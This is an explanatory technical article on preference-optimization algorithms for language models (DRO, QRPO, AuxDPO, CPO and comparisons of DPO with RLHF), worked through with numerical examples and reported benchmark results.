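### Learning V(x) with a second network

In May 2024, Richemond and colleagues proposed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which treats V as a second unknown and minimizes L over both π and V. It seems risky to let a free function absorb part of the reward, but they prove that the right answer is unique if μ gives positive probability to exactly the responses that π_ref does. The true pair (π*, V) makes every squared term zero, so it reaches the minimum. If another pair (π̃, Ṽ) also does so, then at every response

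π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − Ṽ(x))/β )

Summing over responses gives 1 on the left, so exp(Ṽ(x)/β) must equal Z(x). Hence Ṽ = V and π̃ = π*. Training needs no separate constraint to link the two networks, because the requirement that probabilities sum to one already links them.

No real data set meets the condition on μ. If x1 has scores for A and B but not C, any V(x1) above 1.274 gives zero loss, and C gets the remaining probability. DPO on a single pair leaves the scale undetermined in the same way. If only A has a score, any V(x1) above 0.307 gives zero loss. When each prompt has one score, the V network can estimate how easy a prompt is only from similar prompts, as the prompt classifier in Binary Classifier Optimization does.

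Suppose that the V network gets it wrong. Let π_V be the best policy for a fixed, possibly mistaken V, and let V^π(x) be the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the data. Richemond and colleagues prove that for every response

| log( π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) | ≤ (2/β) max_y | ( V^{π_V}(x) − V(x) ) ( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

The first factor is the average error that remains after training, and it is zero when V is correct. The second is zero when the data come from the trained policy. When neither factor is zero, errors in V have an effect, which is larger at small β.

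Prompts x1 and x2, whose rewards differ by 2 for every response, illustrate the mistakes. Suppose a trainer has unlimited scored responses from the reference policy and uses 2.329, the midpoint of V(x1) and V(x2), for both prompts.

| | V used | True V | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.329 | 1.329 | (0.154, 0.826, 0.020) |
| x2 | 2.329 | 3.329 | (0.454, 0.450, 0.096) |
| *Optimal policy for both* | | | (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) |

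For x1, the largest error in a log probability is 0.95, for response C, while the bound allows 1.71. The errors for the two prompts go in opposite directions, and the gradient explains why. Each training step moves the policy in the direction

β ( r(x,y) − V(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ∇ log π(y|x)

If V is too low, training adds an extra upward push to the probability of every response in the data, which amounts to imitating the data regardless of score. The policy for x2 therefore stays too close to the reference policy that generated the responses. If V is too high, the extra push is downward. For x1, the low-scoring responses then lose too much probability, and that probability shifts to B.

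Reinforcement learning also subtracts a function of the prompt from the reward, but only to reduce the variance of the gradient. Any such function leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the training responses are sampled from the policy π, and the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over those responses is zero. Richemond and colleagues point out that the average over responses from μ is generally not zero, so a wrong V biases the update. When the data come from π_ref and the model is unrestricted, a wrong V does not bias the first step, since π still equals π_ref, but the bias grows as π moves away from π_ref. With human-written answers, a wrong V can bias even the first step.

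Richemond and colleagues suggest using a reward of 1 for a thumbs-up, and 0 is the natural value for a thumbs-down. The squared loss then fits the average label, which is the approval rate. The mathematics stays exact, but the reward changes from r to σ(r). At β = 1, the optimal policy becomes (0.496, 0.346, 0.158) for x1 and (0.502, 0.310, 0.187) for x2. Nearly everyone approves of all three responses to x2, so changing the policy there can raise approval only slightly. A developer who wants the optimal policy for r needs scores on the scale of r.

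The experiments used UltraFeedback and two T5 models, a family that was already old in 2024. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the answers.

| Model | DRO against fine-tuned model | KTO against fine-tuned model | DRO against KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 770 million parameters | 78.9 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 81.5 | 78.2 | 57.5 |

The figures are the percentages of comparisons that the first-named model won. The margins over KTO are many times the reported standard deviations of about 1 point, but they don't isolate the benefit of learning V. DRO trained on numerical scores, while KTO trained only on whether each score was above its batch average. That average was taken across different prompts, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt could count as good. Some prompts in the data also had several scored responses, which makes V easier to learn than it would be from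 a log of user ratings.

A smaller test in the same paper is more informative because it keeps the scores and changes only V. After 10,000 training steps, DRO with a single V for the whole batch beat the fine-tuned model 72.1 per cent of the time. Letting V vary raised this to 76.6 per cent, and the varying-V version won 54.9 per cent of direct comparisons with the single-V version, so varying V helped modestly. DRO also needed a separate network for V. When the policy network had to supply V as well, the win rate against the fine-tuned model fell to 55.5 per cent, which removes most of the benefit of training.

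### Why sampling does not supply Z(x)

A developer who has a reward model could avoid the second network by drawing n responses from π_ref, scoring them and averaging exp(r/β). Matrenok and colleagues calculate how many draws this takes if the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The average has a relative standard error of

√( ( exp(s²/β²) − 1 ) / n )

With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the error is at least as large as Z(x) until n reaches e^100. Matrenok and colleagues say a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio requires this many samples, which they put at about 10^40, but e^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43. To reduce the error to a tenth of Z(x), n would have to be 100 times larger still.

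The number is so large because the sum depends on responses that the reference policy almost never produces. For normal rewards with mean 0, V(x) = s²/(2β) = 5, and under the optimal policy the rewards centre on s²/β = 10, ten standard deviations above the reference average. The reference policy would produce one response that good in about 10^23 draws. The variance criterion requires even more draws, because even rarer responses dominate the variance. Ten draws give a best reward of about 1.5 and an estimate of V(x) of about 1.3. A million draws raise the estimate to about 3.5.

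Nobody knows whether real rewards follow a normal curve that far out, and a reward with an upper limit cannot. But a sample gives no information about the tail beyond its best response, and at small β that tail determines the normalizer. The problem is much milder at large β. With s = 1 and β = 1, about 170 draws are enough to estimate the normalizer with a relative error of 10 per cent.

### Choosing a reward whose normalizer is known

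Z(x) is an average over reference responses, and the only thing about a response that enters the average is its reward. Two prompts with the same distribution of rewards under π_ref therefore have the same Z(x), however different their texts are. Matrenok and colleagues use this in Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), from July 2025. Instead of estimating the distribution's exponential average, they replace the reward with one whose distribution they know:

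q(x,y) = the probability that a response from π_ref has a reward no higher than r(x,y)

A response at the median has q = 0.5, and one that beats everything the reference policy writes has q = 1. If ties have negligible probability, q is uniform between 0 and 1 for responses from π_ref, since exactly a share t of them fall at or below the quantile t. The normalizer is then an elementary integral:

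Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

At β = 0.1 this is 0.1 × 22,025 = 2,203, so V = 0.1 × log 2,203 = 0.770 for every prompt. Subtracting V gives the targets.

| Quantile q | Target log(π/π_ref) | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.20 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | −2.70 | 0.067 |
| 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | +1.30 | 3.7 |
| 1.00 | +2.30 | 10 |

Only the top 23 per cent of reference responses should become more likely. Using a single reference point, as KTO does, in effect assumes that V is the same for every prompt. QRPO changes the rewards so that this assumption holds. For example, x1 and x2 have identical quantiles, because adding 2 to every reward does not change the order of the responses.

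The developer must still estimate the quantile q. Before training, the developer draws n reference responses for each prompt and calculates the fraction that score no higher than the training response. The standard error of this estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is at most 0.16 for n = 10 and does not grow as β shrinks. The log-ratio target divides the estimate by β, so at β = 0.1 its standard error can reach about 1.6, but the errors average out over many examples because the estimate of q is unbiased.

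With n = 1, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the single reference response and 0 otherwise. The method then again compares two responses to the same prompt, although only one of them enters the loss. QRPO also does not solve the problem of the ordinary user log, because users have not scored the reference responses. The developer needs a reward model or an automatic check to score them.

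The formula fails when many responses have the same reward. Suppose programs are rewarded for passing tests, and 30 per cent of the reference policy's programs for some problem pass them all. Those programs all have q = 1, so at β = 0.1 the formula would make each of them ten times as likely as under the reference policy, giving them an impossible total probability of 3. If no other rewards are tied, the correct V is 0.881 instead of 0.770, and the correct factor is about 3.3. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, which estimates the frequency of each value. They treat the share of tests passed as continuous, which is doubtful for any problem that the model often solves completely.

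### What the new reward changes about the goal

QRPO finds the optimum of the penalized objective for q, which is generally a different policy from the optimum for r. The quantile keeps the order of the responses to a prompt but discards the distances between them. If the reference policy's answers to one prompt all score between 9.0 and 9.1, and its answers to another range from 0 to 10, QRPO moves the policy equally far from the reference on both prompts, although the reward can barely improve on the first. Under the original objective, the optimal policy would diverge far from the reference only where the reward justified it.

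This weakens the paper's objection that DPO learns the same from a pair scored 9 and 10 as from a pair scored 0 and 1. The quantile distinguishes two such pairs if they answer the same prompt, but it may not if they answer different prompts, because each score counts only relative to what the reference policy does on that prompt.

Using q as the reward also has benefits. A given β has the same meaning for every reward model and every kind of task, and if a reward model gives one response an absurdly high score, that response's target can be no higher than that of the best ordinary response. If the reward is log q instead, the optimal policy is exactly the one that draws 1/β + 1 responses from the reference policy and keeps the best, so at β = 0.1 it is a best-of-11 policy. Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO's optimum as an approximation to this policy. In preliminary runs, they found that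 log q worked slightly worse than q.

Developers can restore some shape to the reward distribution by applying a function f to the quantile, which gives Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt. If f is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the rewards are normal again and V = 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, V is 5, the value that direct sampling failed to estimate. But this formula holds only for the normal shape, and a response's reward now depends on exactly how close its quantile is to 1. Measuring that takes many reference responses, so the sampling problem now affects the reward instead of the normalizer.

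### How well QRPO worked

On the LeetCode exercises, the average pass rate was 32.7 per cent for QRPO, 30.2 for DPO and 26.1 for REBEL. Fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered the starting model's rate from 20.9 to 18.8. QRPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 percentage points, but the standard deviations over three runs were 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, and the final test used only about 114 problems. This is reasonable evidence that QRPO is at least as good as DPO on these exercises, and weaker evidence that it is better.

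For general chat, the table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent. Magpie-Air is a data set of prompts and answers that a stronger model wrote.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
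| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |

In the comparison, each method got 225 training runs, settings were chosen on separate validation data, and labels or scores came from the same reward model wherever possible. QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, but on Mistral it led SimPO by 0.4 points in one column and tied with it in the other. Without the correction for length, QRPO lost to both DPO and SimPO on Mistral with Magpie-Air. REBEL is the most direct comparison, since it uses numerical rewards and cancels V(x) by differencing. QRPO beat REBEL everywhere, but the two also optimize different rewards, so the gap could come from QRPO's use of quantiles rather than its use of single responses.

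It is also unclear how much the exact normalizer contributed, because the best chat results came at β = 0.0003. There V is 0.9976, and the target log ratio for a median response is about −1,660, which no training run comes near. When each prompt has only one reference response, as on Magpie-Air, every quantile is 0 or 1. At the start of training, the loss then pushes a losing response down about 400 times as strongly as it pushes a winning one up. Training at this β therefore consists almost entirely of making poor responses less likely and relying on the model to move the probability to better ones.

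Matrenok and colleagues had argued that fixed targets would keep probability from drifting to unseen responses, but they report that at β = 0.01 and below, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses in their preference data fell. The formula predicts this at β = 0.01, because the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91, below the threshold of 0.954 for an increase. At β = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.770, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With very small β, the model improved quickly at first and later deteriorated sharply.

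For training on many tasks, they recommend a larger β and several rounds, with each round's result becoming the next reference policy. If the reward stays fixed, N rounds at β lead to the same optimum as one round at β/N, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). But the reward changes between rounds if the developer remeasures the quantiles against each new reference policy. After two rounds at β = 0.1, a response that began at the 0.9 quantile would have 0.07 times its original probability with remeasured quantiles, compared with 2.7 times with fixed ones.

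### Normalizers in online training

By 2026, the question had come up again in training agents whose episodes last for minutes. Many machines generate these episodes with slightly out-of-date copies of the model while the trainer updates the newest copy. Each prompt may get only one response, and it comes from an older copy than the one being trained. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) analyses the squared loss for this case, using the copy that generated the response as π_ref. The paper, which Zhang revised on 5 October 2026, is theoretical and leaves large-scale tests for later.

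An identity in the paper shows what the simplest substitute for V(x), the average reward, leaves out:

V(x) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ r(x,y) ] + β KL(π_ref ‖ π*)

For x1 at β = 1, this is 1.1 + 0.229 = 1.329. When β is large, the second term is close to Var(r)/(2β), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference policy, so the error is larger for prompts with more varied rewards. For x1, the variance is 0.49.

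| β | V(x1) | Average reward | Omitted term | Var(r)/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.124 | 1.1 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1.329 | 1.1 | 0.229 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | 1.880 | 1.1 | 0.780 | 2.450 |

At β = 0.1 the variance formula is useless, and the average reward is far too low as an estimate of V(x). When the squared loss uses the average reward in place of V(x), this error becomes part of the target. GRPO can subtract an average reward without this problem because its responses come from the policy being trained, where subtracting a function of the prompt does not bias the gradient.

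The other obvious substitute is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over a sample, often called log-mean-exp. The average is an unbiased estimate of Z(x), but the logarithm curves downwards, so an overestimate of Z(x) raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Zhang proves that the resulting estimate of V(x) is too low on average. For x1 at β = 1, the estimate's expected value is 1.1 with one response, 1.212 with two and about 1.30 with eight. An estimate that is too low adds imitation of the data, as it did for x2 under DRO.

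Estimating V(x) from a single response causes a worse problem than bias, because the estimate equals that response's own reward. The reward minus the estimate is then zero, and a policy that starts at π_ref gets no training signal. The variance loss, which comes from choosing the V(x) that best fits the group of responses, is also zero for a group of one. Information about V(x) therefore has to come from other data.

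Zhang describes several ways of learning it from other prompts. For a task with a simple pass or fail, worth 1 or 0, V(x) depends only on the reference policy's success rate ρ(x):

V(x) = β log( 1 − ρ(x) + ρ(x) exp(1/β) )

A network can learn to predict ρ(x) from past attempts, and the formula then gives the normalizer. For other rewards with a known maximum M, the network can predict the average of exp((r − M)/β), which never exceeds 1. Training it to predict these rewards directly would be a mistake, since it would learn the average reward. DRO's network avoids this because its training target subtracts the policy's log ratio from the reward. For x1, the target's average is 1.1 at the start, when the log ratios are zero, and rises to 1.329 as the policy approaches the optimum.

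The pass-or-fail formula makes a learned normalizer a measure of how hard a prompt is. At β = 0.1:

| Success rate | V(x) | Target log(π/π_ref) for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.314 | 6.86 |
| 1% | 0.540 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 0.770 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.931 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.989 | 0.11 |

A low V(x) means that the model rarely solves the prompt, so a successful response should become much more likely. Except at the lowest success rates, its probability should increase by a factor of very nearly 1/ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the success rate. The error in the targets therefore depends on the proportional error in the predicted rate. Confusing 1 per cent with 2 per cent shifts the targets by 0.69, while confusing 50 per cent with 51 per cent barely changes them.

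Sampling is also far more practical here than for normal rewards. At a success rate of 10 per cent, a hundred attempts are enough to estimate V(x) to within about 0.03. But at 0.1 per cent, sixteen attempts will nearly always all fail, giving an estimate of 0 instead of 0.314.

V(x) measures difficulty for one particular policy, so it goes out of date when that policy changes. If the reference policy for x1 improves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), V(x1) at β = 1 rises from 1.329 to 1.838. Zhang therefore requires a separate normalizer for each copy of the model that generated data, and warns against estimating it from responses filtered by outcome. For example, discarding failures would make every prompt look easy.

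Zhang's preferred method avoids learning V(x) by posing the problem one token at a time. Each token's reward is its advantage, which is how much the token raises the expected final reward if the old copy writes the rest. Advantages average zero under the old copy. The constant that best fits the current policy at each token is β times the divergence of the new copy's next-token distribution from the old copy's. The trainer can compute this constant from the two distributions or estimate it from a few extra sampled tokens. Zhang proves that one complete response per prompt then gives an unbiased gradient, without a network for V(x) or the advantages.

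As with QRPO, the drawback is that the method optimizes a different objective. Suppose an agent first chooses between two options with equal reference probability, one leading to x1 and the other to a guaranteed reward of 1.2. The old copy would average 1.1 in x1, so at β = 1 the token-level method favours the guaranteed reward and chooses x1 with probability 0.475. The optimal policy for whole responses chooses x1 with probability 0.532, because it would answer x1 better than the old copy does, with a value of 1.329. Repeating the update with newer copies can correct this, since the average reward in x1 rises as the model's answers improve.

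## What changes when the model cannot represent every policy

The theorem that every class of equivalent rewards contains a log-ratio reward assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a real network may be unable to represent the optimal policy π*. Z(x) still cancels in that case, but DPO replaces π* with the model being trained, which assumes that some setting of the weights makes the model equal to π*.

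### Most classes have no member that the model can reach

Suppose a prompt has m possible responses and the model has d adjustable parameters. The classes of equivalent rewards form a space of m − 1 dimensions, because m − 1 reward differences can vary freely. As the parameters vary, the model's log ratios trace out a surface of at most d dimensions in that space. A large model might have d = 8 billion, far less than the number of possible texts, so almost every class lies off the surface, just as almost every point in a plane lies off a given curve.

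Each reward class still contains the log ratio of at most one policy, because the proof of uniqueness requires only that probabilities sum to one. But most classes now contain no log ratio that the model can produce, so the theorem's existence claim fails.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses and one parameter θ. Its rewards are equivalent to the (1, 2, 0) of prompt x1, but its reference policy gives A, B and C a third each. The model can represent only the policies

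π_θ = ( e^θ, e^(−θ), 1 ) / ( 1 + e^θ + e^(−θ) )

Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and the probability of C always lies between the other two. The reference policy is θ = 0. With β = 1, the log ratios of A, B and C are (θ, −θ, 0) minus log((1 + e^θ + e^(−θ))/3), which cancels when we subtract one log ratio from another. No single θ matches the judges' reward. B's log ratio would have to exceed A's by 1, which requires θ = −0.5; A's would have to exceed C's by 1, which requires θ = 1; and B's would have to exceed C's by 2, which requires θ = −2.

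### The result depends on which pairs judges compare

When no policy fits, DPO finds a compromise. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it minimizes

Σ n(y1,y2) KL( judges' preference between y1 and y2 ‖ preference implied by the policy )

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y1,y2) is the number of times that judges compared them. They describe this as projecting the judges' reward onto the surface of reachable log ratios. If some policy matches every preference, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts decide which preferences the policy will get wrong.

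If judges compare A with C 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times, the minimum is at θ = 0.40. With equal counts, it is at θ = −0.43.

| Preference | Judges | Policy after unequal counts | Policy after equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| A over C | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The judges prefer A to C, and this model can learn that only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of B. With the unequal counts, the weighted sum is 6.3 at θ = 0.40 and 12.6 at θ = −0.43, so DPO produces the policy that ranks the best response last. B falls from a probability of 0.33 to 0.21, A rises to 0.47, and the expected reward drops from 1 to 0.90. This is worse than likelihood displacement, because the better response loses probability to a worse one.

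More judgements in the same proportions, a better optimizer or a different β would not fix the failure. The loss depends on θ only through the product βθ, so changing β rescales θ without changing its sign. Judges have compared every pair, so missing comparisons are not the cause either. The failure does require a fairly lopsided data set. If the A–B and B–C counts are equal, θ comes out positive only when judges compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of those pairs.

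Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage training. If the reward model learns (1, 2, 0) exactly, the policy step maximizes J over the policies that the model can represent. The reference policy is one of them, so the best J cannot be lower than the reference's, and the expected reward can't fall. (With many prompts this holds for the average over prompts, and a restricted model may still do worse on some of them.)

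| Policy, β = 1 | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, unequal counts | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Best policy of this form | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
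| *Best policy without restriction* | | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

Even the best policy of this form makes C more likely than A, because the model cannot make C the least likely. This limit lowers the best achievable J by 0.16, whatever the training method.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, relies on an observation about RLHF with restricted models. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and the best reachable policy depends on the reward only through its correlation with the changes that the model can make. Adding δ(x,y) to the reward therefore makes no difference, to a first approximation, if

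E[ δ(x,y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from the reference policy. A function of the prompt alone always satisfies this, but for a restricted model many other functions do too. In the example, δ need only be the same for A and B. The rewards (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 3) then lead to nearly the same policy at large β, although judges with the second set would prefer C to both alternatives.

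A restricted model therefore has larger classes of rewards that share an optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that each larger class again corresponds to exactly one log-ratio reward, if one treats the log ratios as linear in the parameters. But the rewards in a larger class no longer all predict the same preferences. DPO needs both the unique log-ratio reward and the matching preferences, because it replaces the judges' reward with the log ratio inside the preference model.

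AuxDPO gives each response an adjustable offset δ, adds it to the log ratio in the DPO loss, and requires the offsets to satisfy the condition above. In the example,

(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The first part is the policy's log ratio at θ = −0.5, apart from a constant, and the second is a permitted offset. Together they match all three preferences exactly, so the counts no longer matter. After training, the developer discards the offsets. The exact optimum at β = 1 is θ = −1.00 rather than −0.50, because β is too small for the approximation to be accurate, but J is only 0.03 lower at −0.50 than at the optimum.

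It is less certain that this example carries over to a real model. A data set of n pairs has 2n offsets, and the condition imposes one equation for each of the d parameters. Gopalan and colleagues note that n is usually far smaller than d. If the gradients of the 2n responses are linearly independent, the condition forces every offset to be zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues use a penalty to enforce the condition only within each small batch, and add a small bonus for large offsets to keep them from shrinking to zero.

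The same count is relevant to how close large models come to the unrestricted case. If the gradients are linearly independent, a small change in the weights can produce any set of small changes in the log ratios of the training responses. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, so a model with 8 billion parameters may be able to fit all of the data set's recorded preferences at once, even though it can represent only a small fraction of all possible policies. The conflict between pairs in the example would then not arise in the training data. It would still be unclear how the fit carries over to responses that nobody compared. Nobody has established that a real model's gradients are independent in this sense, but the fact that d is smaller than the number of possible texts does not show that real data sets produce the conflict either.

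Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten answer choices each. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model either on UltraFeedback or on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to other MMLU-Pro questions. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the preferred response's probability.

| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback, per cent | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro pairs, per cent |
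|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

RewardBench 2 tests whether a model ranks good responses above bad ones. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback with DPO reduced its accuracy on this benchmark by 8 per cent relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18 per cent.

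Another test varied the share of the model's layers that training could change. Accuracy generally rose with this share, but gained little above 75 per cent. AuxDPO clearly beat DPO when training could change only the last layer or a small adapter within it, which fits the explanation because these models are the most restricted. But AuxDPO also led by a wide margin when every weight could change, where the restriction should matter least. The experiments don't include a model trained by the two-stage method, so they don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF policy. The offsets might help for another reason, such as allowing the model to fit some of the recorded preferences only partly.

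### Must the optimal policy favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise an objection that sounds similar but has a different source. They claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if, for every pair in the data, the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The formula for π* gives

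log( π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )/β

so the condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough to outweigh the reward. With the original reference policy for x1, the log ratio of B's probability to A's starts at −0.511. The reward adds 1 at β = 1 but only 0.1 at β = 10, which leaves −0.411, so at β = 10 the optimal policy still writes A more often.

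Yang and colleagues argue that when the condition fails, DPO can get stuck at policies that favour the preferred response more than the reference policy did but still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. They point out that DPO's gradient shrinks for these policies. In the β = 10 example, the weight on a judgement for B falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.006 by the time B is as likely as A.

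But DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in this example. If 73 per cent of judges in the data prefer B to A, the DPO loss is lowest when B's log ratio exceeds A's by 1. At β = 10 that puts the log ratio of their probabilities at −0.411, as in RLHF. The RLHF optimum is itself one of the policies that Yang and colleagues call undesirable. They concede in an appendix that log ratios can validly replace rewards whether or not their condition holds, and that RLHF also favours the rejected response when the condition fails.

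Their proof that the objectives differ depends on an assumption about the labels. They start at the RLHF optimum, shift some probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and note that the DPO loss falls. This happens if the data contain only verdicts for the preferred response, because a larger difference in log ratios always lowers the loss on such a verdict. But the loss would then also fall at β = 1, where their condition for the two methods to agree holds. Their proof that the methods agree under that condition instead assumes that the data contain both verdicts in the judges' true proportions. A reward model trained only on verdicts for the preferred response would also make the reward difference as large as it could, and the policy trained on it would shift toward that response too.

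The objection therefore doesn't depend on what the model can represent, since the argument allows the policy to be any distribution. Part of the objection concerns data in which every pair has a single verdict, the case for which Azar and colleagues designed IPO. The rest concerns the objective that DPO shares with RLHF, which includes a penalty that can leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. A developer may not want such a penalty, but that is a reason to change the goal of both methods.

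Yang and colleagues do change the goal. Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds γ times the average of log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) to the RLHF objective. In the DPO loss this becomes a margin that the preferred response must overcome:

−log σ( ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l) − γ [ 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

For x1 at β = 10, any γ above 0.77 makes B more likely than A. The exact condition for the optimum contains the probabilities under the new optimal policy. CPO uses the reference policy's probabilities instead, to keep the margin fixed during training.

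For real texts, the formula gives margins too large to use without rescaling. If a response has a probability of 10^−107, which is ordinary for a long text, the margin would exceed 10^106 at γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments. Every pair would then get full gradient weight no matter how long training ran. The bound on the error from substituting the reference probabilities doesn't cover this value of γ either, because at β = 0.1 it requires γ to be below 0.02, even if the reference policy gave both responses a probability of 1.

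Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed in 45.5 per cent of the preference pairs they examined for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model at β = 0.1. The reward difference divided by β averaged 0.20, while the log ratio of the two reference probabilities had a standard deviation of 46.7, so the failure rate is almost the same as the share of pairs in which the reference policy assigns the rejected response a higher probability. Each additional token lowers a text's probability, so a pair with a longer preferred response will often fail the condition even if the model writes good long answers. The rewards also look badly scaled for this purpose. At β = 0.1, the average reward difference is only 0.02, and under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would choose the preferred response only 50.5 per cent of the time at that difference.

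CPO did somewhat better than DPO in ordinary training. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 32.6 per cent, against 28.9 per cent for DPO, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6 per cent, against 25.1 per cent. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately used a bad reference policy, which they made by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data. They then trained on the remaining pairs.

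| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition, per cent | DPO win rate, per cent | CPO win rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9 | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.8 | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 16.0 | 24.3 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, scored by a newer judge than in the main test. They are good evidence that a margin helps a model move away from a poor starting point, but they are not evidence that DPO departs from RLHF. RLHF would penalize the model for leaving the same poor reference policy, and the experiment has no RLHF model for comparison.

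### Two-stage training has restrictions of its own

The guarantee that RLHF cannot lower the expected reward assumes the reward model is accurate, but a reward model is also a finite network, often of the same design as the policy. Suppose it can represent only rewards of the form φ × (1, −1, 0) in the three-response example. Training it on the unequal counts gives φ = 0.40, by the same calculation as for DPO. The policy step at β = 1 then gives θ = 0.40, the same bad policy that DPO produces. Two-stage training avoids this failure only if the reward model can represent rewards that the policy's log ratios cannot.

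*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether RLHF, DPO or online DPO performs best depends on which model, the reward model or the policy, is too limited. Online DPO collects new comparisons as the policy changes. It can outperform both other methods when the reward model and the policy have matching restrictions and neither can represent the truth. The paper also constructs a case with a sparse reward in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn a useful reward model, so the methods can differ even when neither model is too limited.

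Online DPO's success in some of these cases suggests that the choice of pairs matters as well as the number of stages. In the three-response example, drawing both responses from the uniform reference policy would produce equal counts on average, and DPO would then improve on the reference. If the developer also had numerical rewards and fitted their differences by squared error, as REBEL does, the solution would be θ = −0.50, the same as AuxDPO's. This agreement holds in general at large β. For pairs drawn from the reference policy, both the least-squares fit and the restricted RLHF optimum depend on the reward only through its correlation with the changes the model can make.

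*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues for RLHF by comparing how fast each method's loss of reward grows with the preference model's error, γ (unrelated to CPO's γ). DPO's loss is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². At γ = 0.08, γ² is about 0.006, but the constants multiplying γ and γ² could differ between the methods. The result also assumes that the reward model can come within a multiple of γ² of the true reward, and much of RLHF's advantage comes from that assumption. *The Deterministic Horizon* cautions that the result does not make RLHF preferable in every case.

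Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume instead that the model can represent the best policy, and they bound the reward lost when other components are wrong. Their bound for two-stage training grows with the error in the reward model. The bound for DPO has no such term but grows with the mismatch between the reference policy in the loss and whatever generated the responses. These are upper bounds, so they cannot rank the two methods, but they do show that each method depends on a component that the other can tolerate getting wrong.

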